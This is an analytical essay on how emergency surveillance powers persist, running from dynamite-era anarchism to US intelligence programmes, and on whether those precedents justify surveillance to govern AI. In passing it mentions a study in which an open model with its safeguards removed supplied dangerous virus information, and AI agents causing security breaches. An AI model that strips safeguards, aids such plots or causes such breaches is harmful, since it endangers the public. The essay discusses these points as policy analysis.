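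Surveillance quite often grew without a new weapon. Randall Law, who introduced the roundtable by Law and colleagues, notes that European states built up political surveillance in the early nineteenth century, before dynamite, in response to a largely imaginary threat of terrorism. The registers of Roma and the FBI's campaign against the Communist Party did not depend on a new weapon either.

Cronin's comparison of dynamite, a success, with guncotton, a failure, helps to explain why attackers chose one explosive over the other. It cannot show why one government responded by licensing the explosive while another kept files on anyone who shared the bombers' politics.

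Judging by these cases, technology shaped new powers more than it caused them. Explosives licences and metal detectors would make little sense without explosives and airliners. But whether a government also began watching people's politics depended more on whether it could connect the attacker with a movement, and on what its police already wanted, than on the technology.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the ratchet its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how wars and the Great Depression enlarged American government. He divides each crisis into five stages:

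1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate.
2. The crisis begins, and the public wants something done at once. With little time for debate, officials can follow their own preferences more than usual, and they take on new authority.
3. They keep this authority while the crisis lasts.
4. Afterwards they give up much of it, but government remains larger than it would have been without the crisis.
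5. Normal growth resumes from this higher level, and government does not return to its old path.

Higgs explains the second stage by the way governments hide costs. To hire enough soldiers for a big war, a government would have to raise taxes steeply, and voters would see the cost. If it drafts them at low pay, the soldiers bear much of the cost, which never appears in the budget. The fourth stage is incomplete partly because new agencies and the people they serve resist cuts, and because court rulings remain as precedents. Higgs puts more weight on a change in beliefs. People who have lived under emergency controls notice that the worst predictions did not come true, and come to accept controls they would once have opposed.

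He was writing about control of the economy, and only part of his argument applies to surveillance. Secret surveillance hides the burden it puts on people even better than a draft does, because conscripts know they have been drafted. But Americans could not have grown used to SHAMROCK, because they had never heard of it. The program lasted thirty years because hardly anyone was in a position to object.

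Higgs's test is also stricter than asking whether a power shrank to its original size. To call the growth of the Bureau of Investigation between 1909 and 1929 a ratchet in his sense, a historian would have to estimate how large the Bureau would have become without the war and the bombs of 1919. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, discusses evidence that crises permanently enlarge the public sector. But the size of the public sector is a poor measure of surveillance, since a small staff can copy many telegrams.

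### Posner and Vermeule's reply

The ratchet idea is that civil liberties shrink and do not recover, just as a ratchet lets a wheel turn only one way. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended judges who defer to the government in an emergency. Their central criticism of the ratchet idea was that its supporters had never found the mechanism that prevents recovery. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2010) supported the idea but admitted that it had not seen a fully satisfactory analysis of it.

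Posner and Vermeule also argued that if emergency powers always lasted, sensible people would know this and take it into account before agreeing to them. They added that long-term changes in technology and population could explain the growth of executive power, with emergencies playing little part, and they pointed to a possible trend in the opposite direction, the expansion of individual rights. Some powers in American history did recede, which supports their case. The wartime laws against disloyal speech lapsed, Stone stopped the Bureau's political investigations, and courts and Congress tightened the rules on wiretaps between 1967 and 1978.

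A year later, in *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) went further and argued that emergencies can free a country from a bad status quo. They credited the Civil War with the end of slavery and the Depression with social security. They agreed with another law professor, Mark Tushnet, that an emergency lets officials enact policies they already wanted but could not get through. But they saw no reason to expect those policies to be worse than the ones officials pursue in normal times, and they thought the public was more likely to be united behind the common good in an emergency.

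The Dutch police reforms of the 1890s fit this account fairly well, because better identification was useful whatever officials said about anarchists. The Palmer raids fit it badly, because most of the people the government wanted to deport were immigrants who could not vote, so the unity of everyone else did not protect them. Posner and Vermeule's examples of progress are also mostly public laws, which voters could judge and reverse, so the argument does not extend to a programme that officials concealed from voters.

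History also shows some of the mechanism they could not find. A permanent Act remains in force until a legislature repeals it, which takes time and votes. An agency's files can survive a change of policy, as the Bureau's did in 1924, and police find other uses for a fingerprint collection. Each of these makes an expansion of powers harder to reverse than it was to introduce, though not impossible to reverse.

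Civil libertarians often explain repressive laws as the result of panic, in which people overestimate dangers that come easily to mind and copy one another's alarm. Vermeule (2005), in *Libertarian Panics*, argued that fear of government can spread in the same way. Americans remember the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, for example, and may therefore see the next security measure as worse than it is.

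Vermeule's argument is plausible, but he needed better evidence. History News Network's *Libertarian Panics* objects that he calls such panics a regular occurrence in American history but gives only two examples, the American Revolution and the opposition to the Patriot Act. After Snowden's disclosures, a column in Reason (2014) said that the Act's critics had not been paranoid enough. That is roughly right about section 215, since even the librarians who opposed it had not foreseen the bulk collection of call records.

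### Donohue and temporary laws

Laura Donohue, a lawyer and historian of British and American counter-terrorism law, gives a political explanation for why powers persist. In *The Cost of Counterterrorism* (2008), she describes a spiral in which legislators pass measures quickly after an attack and often call them temporary. When the measures come up for renewal, anyone who wants to end them has to argue that the danger has passed or that the country can live with it. Few politicians want to risk making that argument shortly before another attack. When another attack does happen, legislators use the existing measures as the starting point for new ones.

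Her Northern Irish and British examples are hard to dismiss. In 1922 the new parliament of Northern Ireland gave its government sweeping powers, for one year, to search, ban and detain. It kept renewing them and made them permanent in 1933, and they lasted until 1973. In November 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament took about two days to pass the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Versions of that Act remained in force until 2001, when a permanent one replaced them. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary who introduced it, later wrote that he did not regret it but would have been horrified to learn how long it would last.

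The British limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge rose and then partly fell back. It was seven days under the 1974 Act. Parliament raised it to 14 days in 2003 and, after the London bombings of 2005, to 28. Tony Blair's government had wanted 90 days, but the House of Commons voted that down and required ministers to renew the 28-day limit every year. In January 2011 a new government let it lapse, and the limit returned to 14 days, half the peak but still twice the level of the 1970s. The renewal requirement helped undo part of the increase.

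Vermeule (2008) defines a rational legislature as one that updates its view of a risk as evidence arrives and delegates power accordingly. On detention, Parliament came closer to this standard than Donohue's spiral would predict, although it took five years.

Other countries' sunset clauses have had mixed results. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons let two powers from 2001 expire, one to detain people before a crime and another to make witnesses answer questions. Parliament restored both in 2013. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2012), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, found that such clauses had led to little serious review in Australia. The Australian parliament gave the country's security service the power to detain people for questioning in 2003, with a three-year limit, and then renewed it for ten years. It abolished the detention power, which the service had never used,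 in 2020.

An expiry date gives opponents of a surveillance power a chance to act, but they still need the votes. An expiry date helps most when legislators can also see how officials have used the power.

### The episodes compared

| Episode and trigger | Power | Still in force? | Later targets | Rollback | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1883: Fenian dynamite | New offence of possessing explosives suspiciously | Yes, with a higher maximum sentence | Anarchists, the IRA, a hobbyist | None | Weak: police caught a major team before the Act |
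| Britain, 1883: the same bombs | Special Irish Branch, a new unit with existing powers | Its successor is | Suffragettes, unions, left-wing protesters | Little before the 2000s | Some arrests, but police agents may have started some plots |
| France, 1893–94: bombs and a stabbing | Wider offences of speech and association | In part, after amendment | Communists | Repeal of one law in 1992 | Unclear: anarchists were also joining unions |
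| Europe, 1898–1904: assassinations | Secret agreements on police contact and expulsion | No, though police cooperation continued | Dutch socialists | States withdrew or lost interest | No known attack prevented |
| United States, 1919: bombs at officials' homes | Radical Division and card index | No, but the files survived it | Black organisations, lawyers who criticised the raids | Stone's order of 1924, which Roosevelt reversed in 1936 | Did not identify the bombers |
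| United States, 1934: bank robbers and kidnappers | New federal crimes; agents could carry guns and make arrests | Yes | Few complaints | None | Caught robbers; effect on crime unknown |
| United States, 1940: war in Europe | Secret wiretaps without a warrant | No | Domestic radicals | Court ruling of 1972, Act of 1978 | Hard to judge: courts would not admit the evidence |
| United States, 1945: end of wartime censorship | SHAMROCK, secret bulk collection of telegrams | No | Civil rights and anti-war activists | Closure in 1975 | The NSA itself no longer thought it valuable |
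| United States, 1956: setbacks in prosecuting communists | COINTELPRO, secret disruption | No | Civil rights groups, students | Closure in 1971, guidelines in 1976 | Little for most targets; it led to assaults |
| United States, 1968–73: hijackings | Screening of all air passengers | Yes, and stricter | Muslims who allegedly refused to inform | None | Hijackings fell, but other measures began at the same time |
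| United States, 1995–2002: a plague order and anthrax letters | Registration of laboratories, checks on staff | Yes | None reported | None | Unclear: the FBI's suspect had authorised access |
| United States, 2001: September 11 | Secret bulk collection of call records | No | The whole population from the start | Ended in stages, 2015–19 | Arguably one unknown suspect in seven years |
| United States, 2001: September 11 | Collection from foreign targets, later section 702 | The law expired in 2026; collection continued | Protesters and political donors, through FBI searches | Tighter rules on searches | Good: first lead in about thirty of some fifty cases |

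Powers over a dangerous object, a place or a defined crime have lasted best, and officials have mostly used them for their original purpose. The powers that spread to other people were usually those that let officials choose whom to watch.

Five of the six powers that have ended were secret, but this does not show that secret powers are short-lived. Historians usually know about a secret programme because somebody exposed it, and exposure usually ended it too. The table cannot include programmes that nobody has exposed, and their absence distorts the evidence about how long powers last as well as what caused them.

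### Whether the powers reduced violence

Governments often claim success because attacks fell after they took a new power. Attacks would often have fallen anyway, since governments tend to act when violence is at its worst. In a country that averages four attacks a year, purely at random, about one year in twenty will bring eight or more. If the government passes a law after each of those years, attacks will fall on average by at least half the following year, even if the law does nothing.

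Other changes may occur around the same time, as with the agreement with Cuba that followed airport screening by six weeks. Attackers may also switch methods. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking rose, so counting only hijackings would overestimate the benefit.

All these doubts apply to a claim that Hammes repeats from Cronin's book. He writes that European governments regulated dynamite and bombings fell, whereas the United States did not regulate it, and bombings there continued until the country dealt with their social causes. But if social reform ended the bombings in America, it may have done so in Europe too, and Jensen's work on Italy suggests that it helped there. The order of events in Britain also doesn't fit the claim, because Parliament had already required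 licences for explosives factories and stores for six years when the Fenians began their campaign.

The counts are also uncertain. Hammes gives 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934. Owen Eagan's reported total for New York alone was more than 7,000, most of them probably criminal. A researcher's choice of which bombs to count could easily hide a law's effect or make it seem to have one it didn't.

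A better test would compare places that gained a power with similar places that did not, before and after the change, and would count attacks by any methods attackers might switch to. The choice of places must not depend on how violent they were. A comparison of this kind arose by accident in Buenos Aires. After a bomb killed 85 people at a Jewish community centre in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions throughout the city. It chose those streets because of terrorism, not car theft. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, found about 75 per cent fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks than on unguarded ones, and no noticeable effect a block or two away.

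That is good evidence that visible police deter car thieves in the places they guard, but bombers are too rare for the same method to show, in one city, whether police deter them too. Research of this quality on counter-terrorism is scarce. *Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) reviewed more than 20,000 publications and found only seven evaluations that were even moderately rigorous.

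Secret surveillance is even harder to test, because it usually covers a whole country, leaving no unwatched area for comparison. Reviewers can instead examine individual plots and ask what investigators would have known without the power, as PCLOB did with the call records. If the agencies let reviewers read the files, this method can show whether a programme produced information that investigators did not already have, but it cannot detect plots that people abandoned for fear of being watched.

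## Whether these precedents support new powers over AI

Writers on both sides of the argument about AI can cite dynamite. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who oppose drastic controls on AI, write that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance, as a case in which Americans accepted more government power because of a new technology. Someone who wants new powers over AI can argue from the same events that governments built institutions to deal with attackers who took up a new weapon, and that AI now calls for something similar.

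### More power for small groups

The case for new powers rests on the claim that technology lets small groups do more harm. Steven Johnson argues that dynamite let a few anarchists frighten governments. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) extends the claim to science in general. He argues that as people understand nature better, they make more powerful tools, and each individual can do more good or harm with them. He asks whether this will eventually produce a "recipe for ruin", meaning cheap, simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one if current institutions stay as they are, and that AI far more capable than humans would lead to its discovery sooner.

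He admits relying partly on intuition, which varies with a person's training. Physicists know how much energy ordinary-looking matter can contain, and economists usually have less sense of this. Expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, deals with a threat much closer to that posed by dynamite. It describes how future AI systems could increase the risk from bomb plots by giving plotters better technical help than they could get elsewhere and by making them harder to detect. The report has not been formally peer reviewed, and it discusses possible effects, not a measured rise in bombings.

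Bombers have often lacked skill, and several of the Fenians' timers failed, for example. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that incompetence and poor logistics still cause many attacks to fail, so better advice could make ordinary attacks deadlier. It contrasts the Boston Marathon bombing, for which it counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) examines what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do before. Its survey of recent papers finds at least four areas of concern, the first listed being propaganda.

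The effect on detection could matter more, because many plots have been discovered through other people. An employee of Alfred Whitehead's chemical supplier reported him, and informants and tips started many of the American terrorism cases since 2001. A plotter who asks a chatbot for help instead of an accomplice or a shopkeeper gives fewer people the chance to report him. The company that runs the chatbot may notice him, as OpenAI noticed the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but no company is watching if he runs a model on his own computer.

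### "We adapted before"

A common reply to such warnings is that societies have always adapted to dangerous technologies. Nielsen accepts that violence between people fell over the past four centuries, even as individuals gained far more power to destroy. He credits cooperation, shared norms and institutions with supplying this safety, and he objects to people who assume this will happen automatically.

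Markets supply some of the pressure to make technology safer. When three of the first jet airliners, the de Havilland Comets, crashed, the danger to passengers was obvious. Sales collapsed, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Chlorofluorocarbons made refrigerators safer to have at home but damaged the ozone layer for decades. This damage did no special harm to the people who bought the refrigerators, and it took an international treaty to phase the chemicals out.

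By this reasoning, dynamite was more like the refrigerator chemicals than the Comet. A builder who bought it got a safer product, and the danger from bombers fell on strangers, so manufacturers had little commercial reason to check who was buying. Governments had to impose licences and train detectives, so the fact that people adapted to dynamite is a poor reason to do nothing about AI.

Past adaptation is a poor reason to accept any particular power. Legal unions may have done more than detectives to reduce anarchist violence in Italy, and J. Edgar Hoover's card index did not identify the bombers of 1919. Anyone who cites past adaptation in support of a proposed power has to show that the power resembles the measures that helped.

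### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most ambitious argument for stronger surveillance. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

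Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. A ban on physics research would only have delayed the discovery, and nobody could have removed every piece of glass. He thinks that after attackers had destroyed a few cities, governments would have raided homes, rewarded informers and monitored people continuously.

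Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing what more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No institution reliably settles the gravest disputes between states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

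Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- Type 1: a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as with the easy atomic bomb.
- Type 2a: powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating technology, for example because whoever strikes first is safe.
- Type 2b: a great many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, like a much worse form of global warming.
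- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and people who mean no harm cause a catastrophe by accident.

Dynamite was easy to use but killed too few people at a time to create a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom doesn't claim that AI has created one either. He says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

Preventive policing mainly addresses Type 1. Bostrom considers the alternatives and finds none that would work in general. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and restricting materials fails if the ingredients are already widely available. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. States would therefore have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Success would depend on how long the preparations took, how visible they were and whether officials could distinguish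 them from behaviour that should stay legal.

To show how far this might go, Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each wearer is doing and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If it cost $140 per person a year, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of world output.

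Bostrom's categories weaken the case for watching the public because of AI. In a note, he gives the race to build superintelligent machines as an example of Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to a less careful rival. He says it is unclear how domestic surveillance would help with Type 2a problems, and that it might make conflict between states worse. Reading what users type would not slow such a race. A government worried about it would need to restrain a few companies and agree on rules with other governments.

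### A surveillance system kept in reserve

Bostrom warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. He claims that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason for stronger surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He does not say that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

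He thinks a government that waited for a clear threat before building the system might not finish in time, because building it would take years and the warning might last only days. He therefore suggests that a state could develop in advance the ability to monitor everyone and leave most of it unused. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that having the capability is a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

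The history of unused powers supports his view of the risk. The power to open letters remained in force after the Mazzini scandal, as did the 1916 budget clause after Harlan Fiske Stone's reforms, and later officials used both. Those officials needed new staff before they could use the powers on a large scale, whereas Bostrom's system would already have its sensors and software in place.

He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Some evidence supports this, since Parliament spent months on the explosives licensing law of 1875 and a single day on the badly worded act of 1883. But both laws dealt with explosives, whereas officials extended surveillance to new targets in calm periods as well as in emergencies, as when Special Branch pursued the Legitimation League.

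Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that the remedy's benefits would outweigh its harms, and suspects there are other solutions. He also points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent.

Bostrom's assumption about motives is also open to question. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city if it were easy. The anarchist attacks give this only mixed support. Émile Henry bombed strangers in a café, but many of the others chose rulers, judges and officials, and a weapon that kills everyone is of little use to someone who wants to start a revolution. Bostrom's answer is that if a weapon were sufficiently destructive, even a tiny number of people willing to use it would be enough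 to cause a catastrophe. He estimates that halving the number of people with such motives might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

### Looking for 120 people among 1.2 billion

Whether monitoring could find such people depends partly on how rare they are and how often the software makes mistakes. To illustrate with entirely assumed figures, suppose that 1.2 billion people use AI services and that 120 of them, one in ten million, are planning mass murder. Suppose also that software flags 90 per cent of the plotters and mistakenly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

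- Plotters flagged: 120 × 0.9 = 108, so the software misses 12.
- Innocent people flagged: about 1.2 billion × 0.001 = 1.2 million.

Only about one alert in 11,000 is genuine.

A defender of screening would say that an alert is only a reason to look again. Suppose human reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the remaining plotters and wrongly pass on 1 per cent of the innocent. They would pass on about 97 plotters and 12,000 innocent people. At ten minutes a case, the review would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people, which a government could easily afford. This estimate is generous because it assumes the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, although both rely on the same words.

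That leaves roughly 120 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom imagines that, after the loss of several great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. No attack using AI has brought the public close to that view, and most people would think it monstrous to imprison 12,000 innocent people to catch 97 plotters. Asking those 12,000 people a few questions each would burden them much less. Whether to screen therefore depends heavily on what officials may do to the people flagged, as well as on the number of false alarms.

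The missed plotters are a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument. Stopping 97 of 120 plotters would save most of the victims if each attack would kill ten people, but it would not prevent disaster if any one of the remaining 23 could devastate civilisation. The authorities would have to catch each plotter with 99.9 per cent reliability to have nearly a nine-in-ten chance of stopping all 120. Surveillance with ordinary error rates could help against ordinary murderers, but it would not protect the kind of world Bostrom describes.

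### Small probabilities of enormous harm

The strongest argument for new powers, despite these drawbacks, is that the harm they are meant to prevent might be enormous. By Jensen's count, anarchists outside Russia killed about five people a year before 1914. The table compares a threat of that size with a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. It assumes that a new power would prevent half the expected deaths, which is probably too optimistic.

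| Assumed threat | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths the power prevents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five deaths every year | 5 | 2.5 |
| A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 100 million deaths | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| A 1-in-1-million yearly chance of 100 million deaths | 100 | 50 |
| A 1-in-100-million yearly chance of 100 million deaths | 1 | 0.5 |

If the chance is 1 in 1,000, a power that prevented only 1 per cent of the expected deaths would save 1,000 lives a year on average, far more than perfect protection against the anarchists would have saved. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the catastrophe would kill fewer people a year on average than the anarchists did. The result depends almost entirely on this probability, which somebody has to estimate.

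The history of dynamite cannot provide an estimate of the yearly chance that a small group will kill 100 million people. No small group did so in the 145 years from 1881 to 2025, but even if the chance had been 1 in 1,000 every year, there would have been an 86 per cent probability of no such catastrophe in those years. This record therefore hardly helps to distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. Dynamite also could not have killed so many people, so its record is even less useful for estimating the risk from a technology that could.

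Nielsen illustrates how long a danger can stay hidden by imagining a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry to start one, it might burn across the planet. He has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why the inhabitants could take little reassurance from centuries without a fire.

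The figure of five deaths a year also does not measure how dangerous the anarchists were, because it counts the people they killed while police were already arresting bombers, guarding rulers and paying informers. If police stopped half the attacks, the threat without them would have been about twice as large. If brutal policing provoked some of the attacks, as Jensen argues, better policing could have reduced the deaths without more surveillance. The recorded deaths alone are not enough to tell whether policing prevented more attacks than it provoked.

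Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the many that have already happened, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

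That is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including those in the table, but not to treat the chance as zero. A government that doesn't choose a number still has to decide what to do. But anyone who uses a guess to justify a power should estimate the power's dangers in the same way. Suppose that a permanent system for monitoring everyone adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a dictatorship that kills 10 million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, which is more than the system saves if the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in a million, but fewer than it saves if the chance is 1 in 1,000. The evidence for this guess is no better than for the others.

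### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology, which organisations adopt gradually and people can keep under control. In a 2026 essay, they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who finds their view of the economy persuasive but thinks AI's unexpected abilities may justify extraordinary government action. They concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case against drastic controls therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

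They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The test works fairly well on older cases. Britain's licences for explosives factories followed an accident and went through Parliament. SHAMROCK affected people whom nobody suspected and bypassed Congress. The measures that do worst on the last two parts of the test include several that officials later used against political opponents.

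They mainly criticize nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people and countries with powerful AI. Nonproliferation worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because the methods are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to license models, ban the open release of some and perhaps control what researchers publish, then repeat all this for the next technology. They ask supporters of such controls where they would stop.

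Their alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Software companies can pay people to report security flaws. Governments can help hospitals, schools and power companies use AI to find their own security flaws, and can require DNA suppliers to screen orders. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI. The authors point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have long outperformed unaided people, and that these tools benefited defenders even though anyone could download them.

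*AI as Normal Technology* also explains why making AI models responsible for preventing misuse leads towards surveillance. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request alone doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Judging that would require much more information about the user, perhaps including his search history. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather filter fraudulent emails when they arrive, which doesn't require investigating everyone who writes a persuasive email.

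*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies to them that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI resembles past technologies. Its author still thinks the policies they propose may be right, because slowing AI would slow defenders while adversaries carried on. A review in Jotwell, a law journal, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

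Bostrom's objection is more serious, because destruction may always be easier than defence for some technologies, and resilience would then fail. Resilience can also be slow to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been bad at building it. Their argument about where to begin is still stronger, since most of their measures would be useful even if they are wrong about AI. Bostrom suggests similar first steps: background checks in some laboratories, closer tracking of materials, and supplying synthetic DNA through a few monitored companies instead of letting anyone own a machine that makes it.

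Resilience still involves some surveillance. DNA screening includes checks on customers, though there are far fewer of them than there are chatbot users.

### How AI differs from dynamite

Each stick of dynamite has to be manufactured and can be used only once, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. Nielsen describes an experiment in which Kevin Esvelt's group asked participants to use two versions of an openly available model to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The original usually refused to help, but a version with its safeguards removed gave some participants nearly all the key information. They might have found it elsewhere, though probably more slowly.

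Controls on copying an AI model have to come before its release, because afterwards a determined plotter can run his own copy, much as Whitehead made his own explosive. Monitoring the users of commercial chatbots then mostly affects people who have no reason to avoid it.

AI is easier to control at the companies that develop the models. Only a few can afford the chips to train the most advanced ones, whereas nineteenth-century chemists could make nitroglycerine in a back room. Inspecting those companies and testing their models would burden far fewer people than monitoring their customers would. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that this advantage may be brief. Nielsen notes that GPT-3 seemed huge and expensive in 2020, but within four years many freely available models were far better and some cost relatively little to train. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that even a few months could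 help defenders repair their systems.

AI may also do harm that no human intended. Police could look for the person who planned to use dynamite, but a badly designed AI system can act dangerously for a user with no criminal purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe of this kind speculative, because researchers do not yet know whether the risk is above zero. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to reject it if it behaves badly. The security breaches by AI agents in 2026 show that such testing does not catch everything, though a breach is much less serious than a catastrophe. To prevent either, governments would need to watch the developers and operators of such systems, and files on the public's opinions would not help.

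Of the differences between AI and earlier technologies, the possible scale of harm most favours new powers, but it is also the least certain. If AI only helps a bomber do what other bombers have done, the history of dynamite is a reasonable guide, and it supports controls at the point of access and ordinary detective work. That history offers little guidance on how much prevention is worth if AI helps someone cause a pandemic.

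Unlike dynamite, AI makes surveillance cheaper. Earlier cases of function creep may therefore understate the danger, because they come from governments that could afford to watch only some of their citizens.

### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen asks whether governments could build surveillance that is good enough to stop catastrophic threats and still compatible with liberal values. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

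His most developed example is DNA screening. Nielsen describes three proposals for using encryption, some of which a project called SecureDNA has built into a prototype:

- The screening service checks an encrypted version of the order, so it never learns what the customer is making.
- The supplier keeps an encrypted record. If a new pandemic virus appears, an independent authority can release a key, like a search warrant, to find out whether anyone ordered it.
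- The list of dangerous sequences stays secret even while trusted experts add to it, so it cannot serve as a catalogue for attackers.

Nielsen acknowledges that someone who watches a new kind of weapon being made may not recognise it, just as a nineteenth-century general would not have understood why the Manhattan Project was enriching uranium. He also acknowledges that defence trains potential attackers, and cites the anthrax letters of 2001.

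His answer to people who say that pervasive surveillance always leads to tyranny is less satisfactory. He says their objection cannot apply to provably beneficial surveillance. That is true by definition, but it does not show that anyone can build such a system. He is also surprised that Apple, Google and the NSA seem to have done so little harm with so much information. However, SHAMROCK would also have looked harmless to the public for the nearly thirty years it stayed secret.

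The DNA screening example would be hard to extend to chatbots. A screening service can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences without knowing anything else about the customer. No such list exists for conversations, so a reviewer would need to read more of what the user had written. Encryption can hide records until someone has a good reason to open them, but people would still have to decide what counts as a good reason.

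People would still make that decision. Nielsen wants institutions with an incentive to check one another, and Bostrom suggests a design in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the system. Louis Post acted as such a check after the Palmer raids. But the secret court created in 1978 refused no applications in its first full year, and the two agencies that would have held the Clipper chip's keys were both part of the government that wanted to listen.
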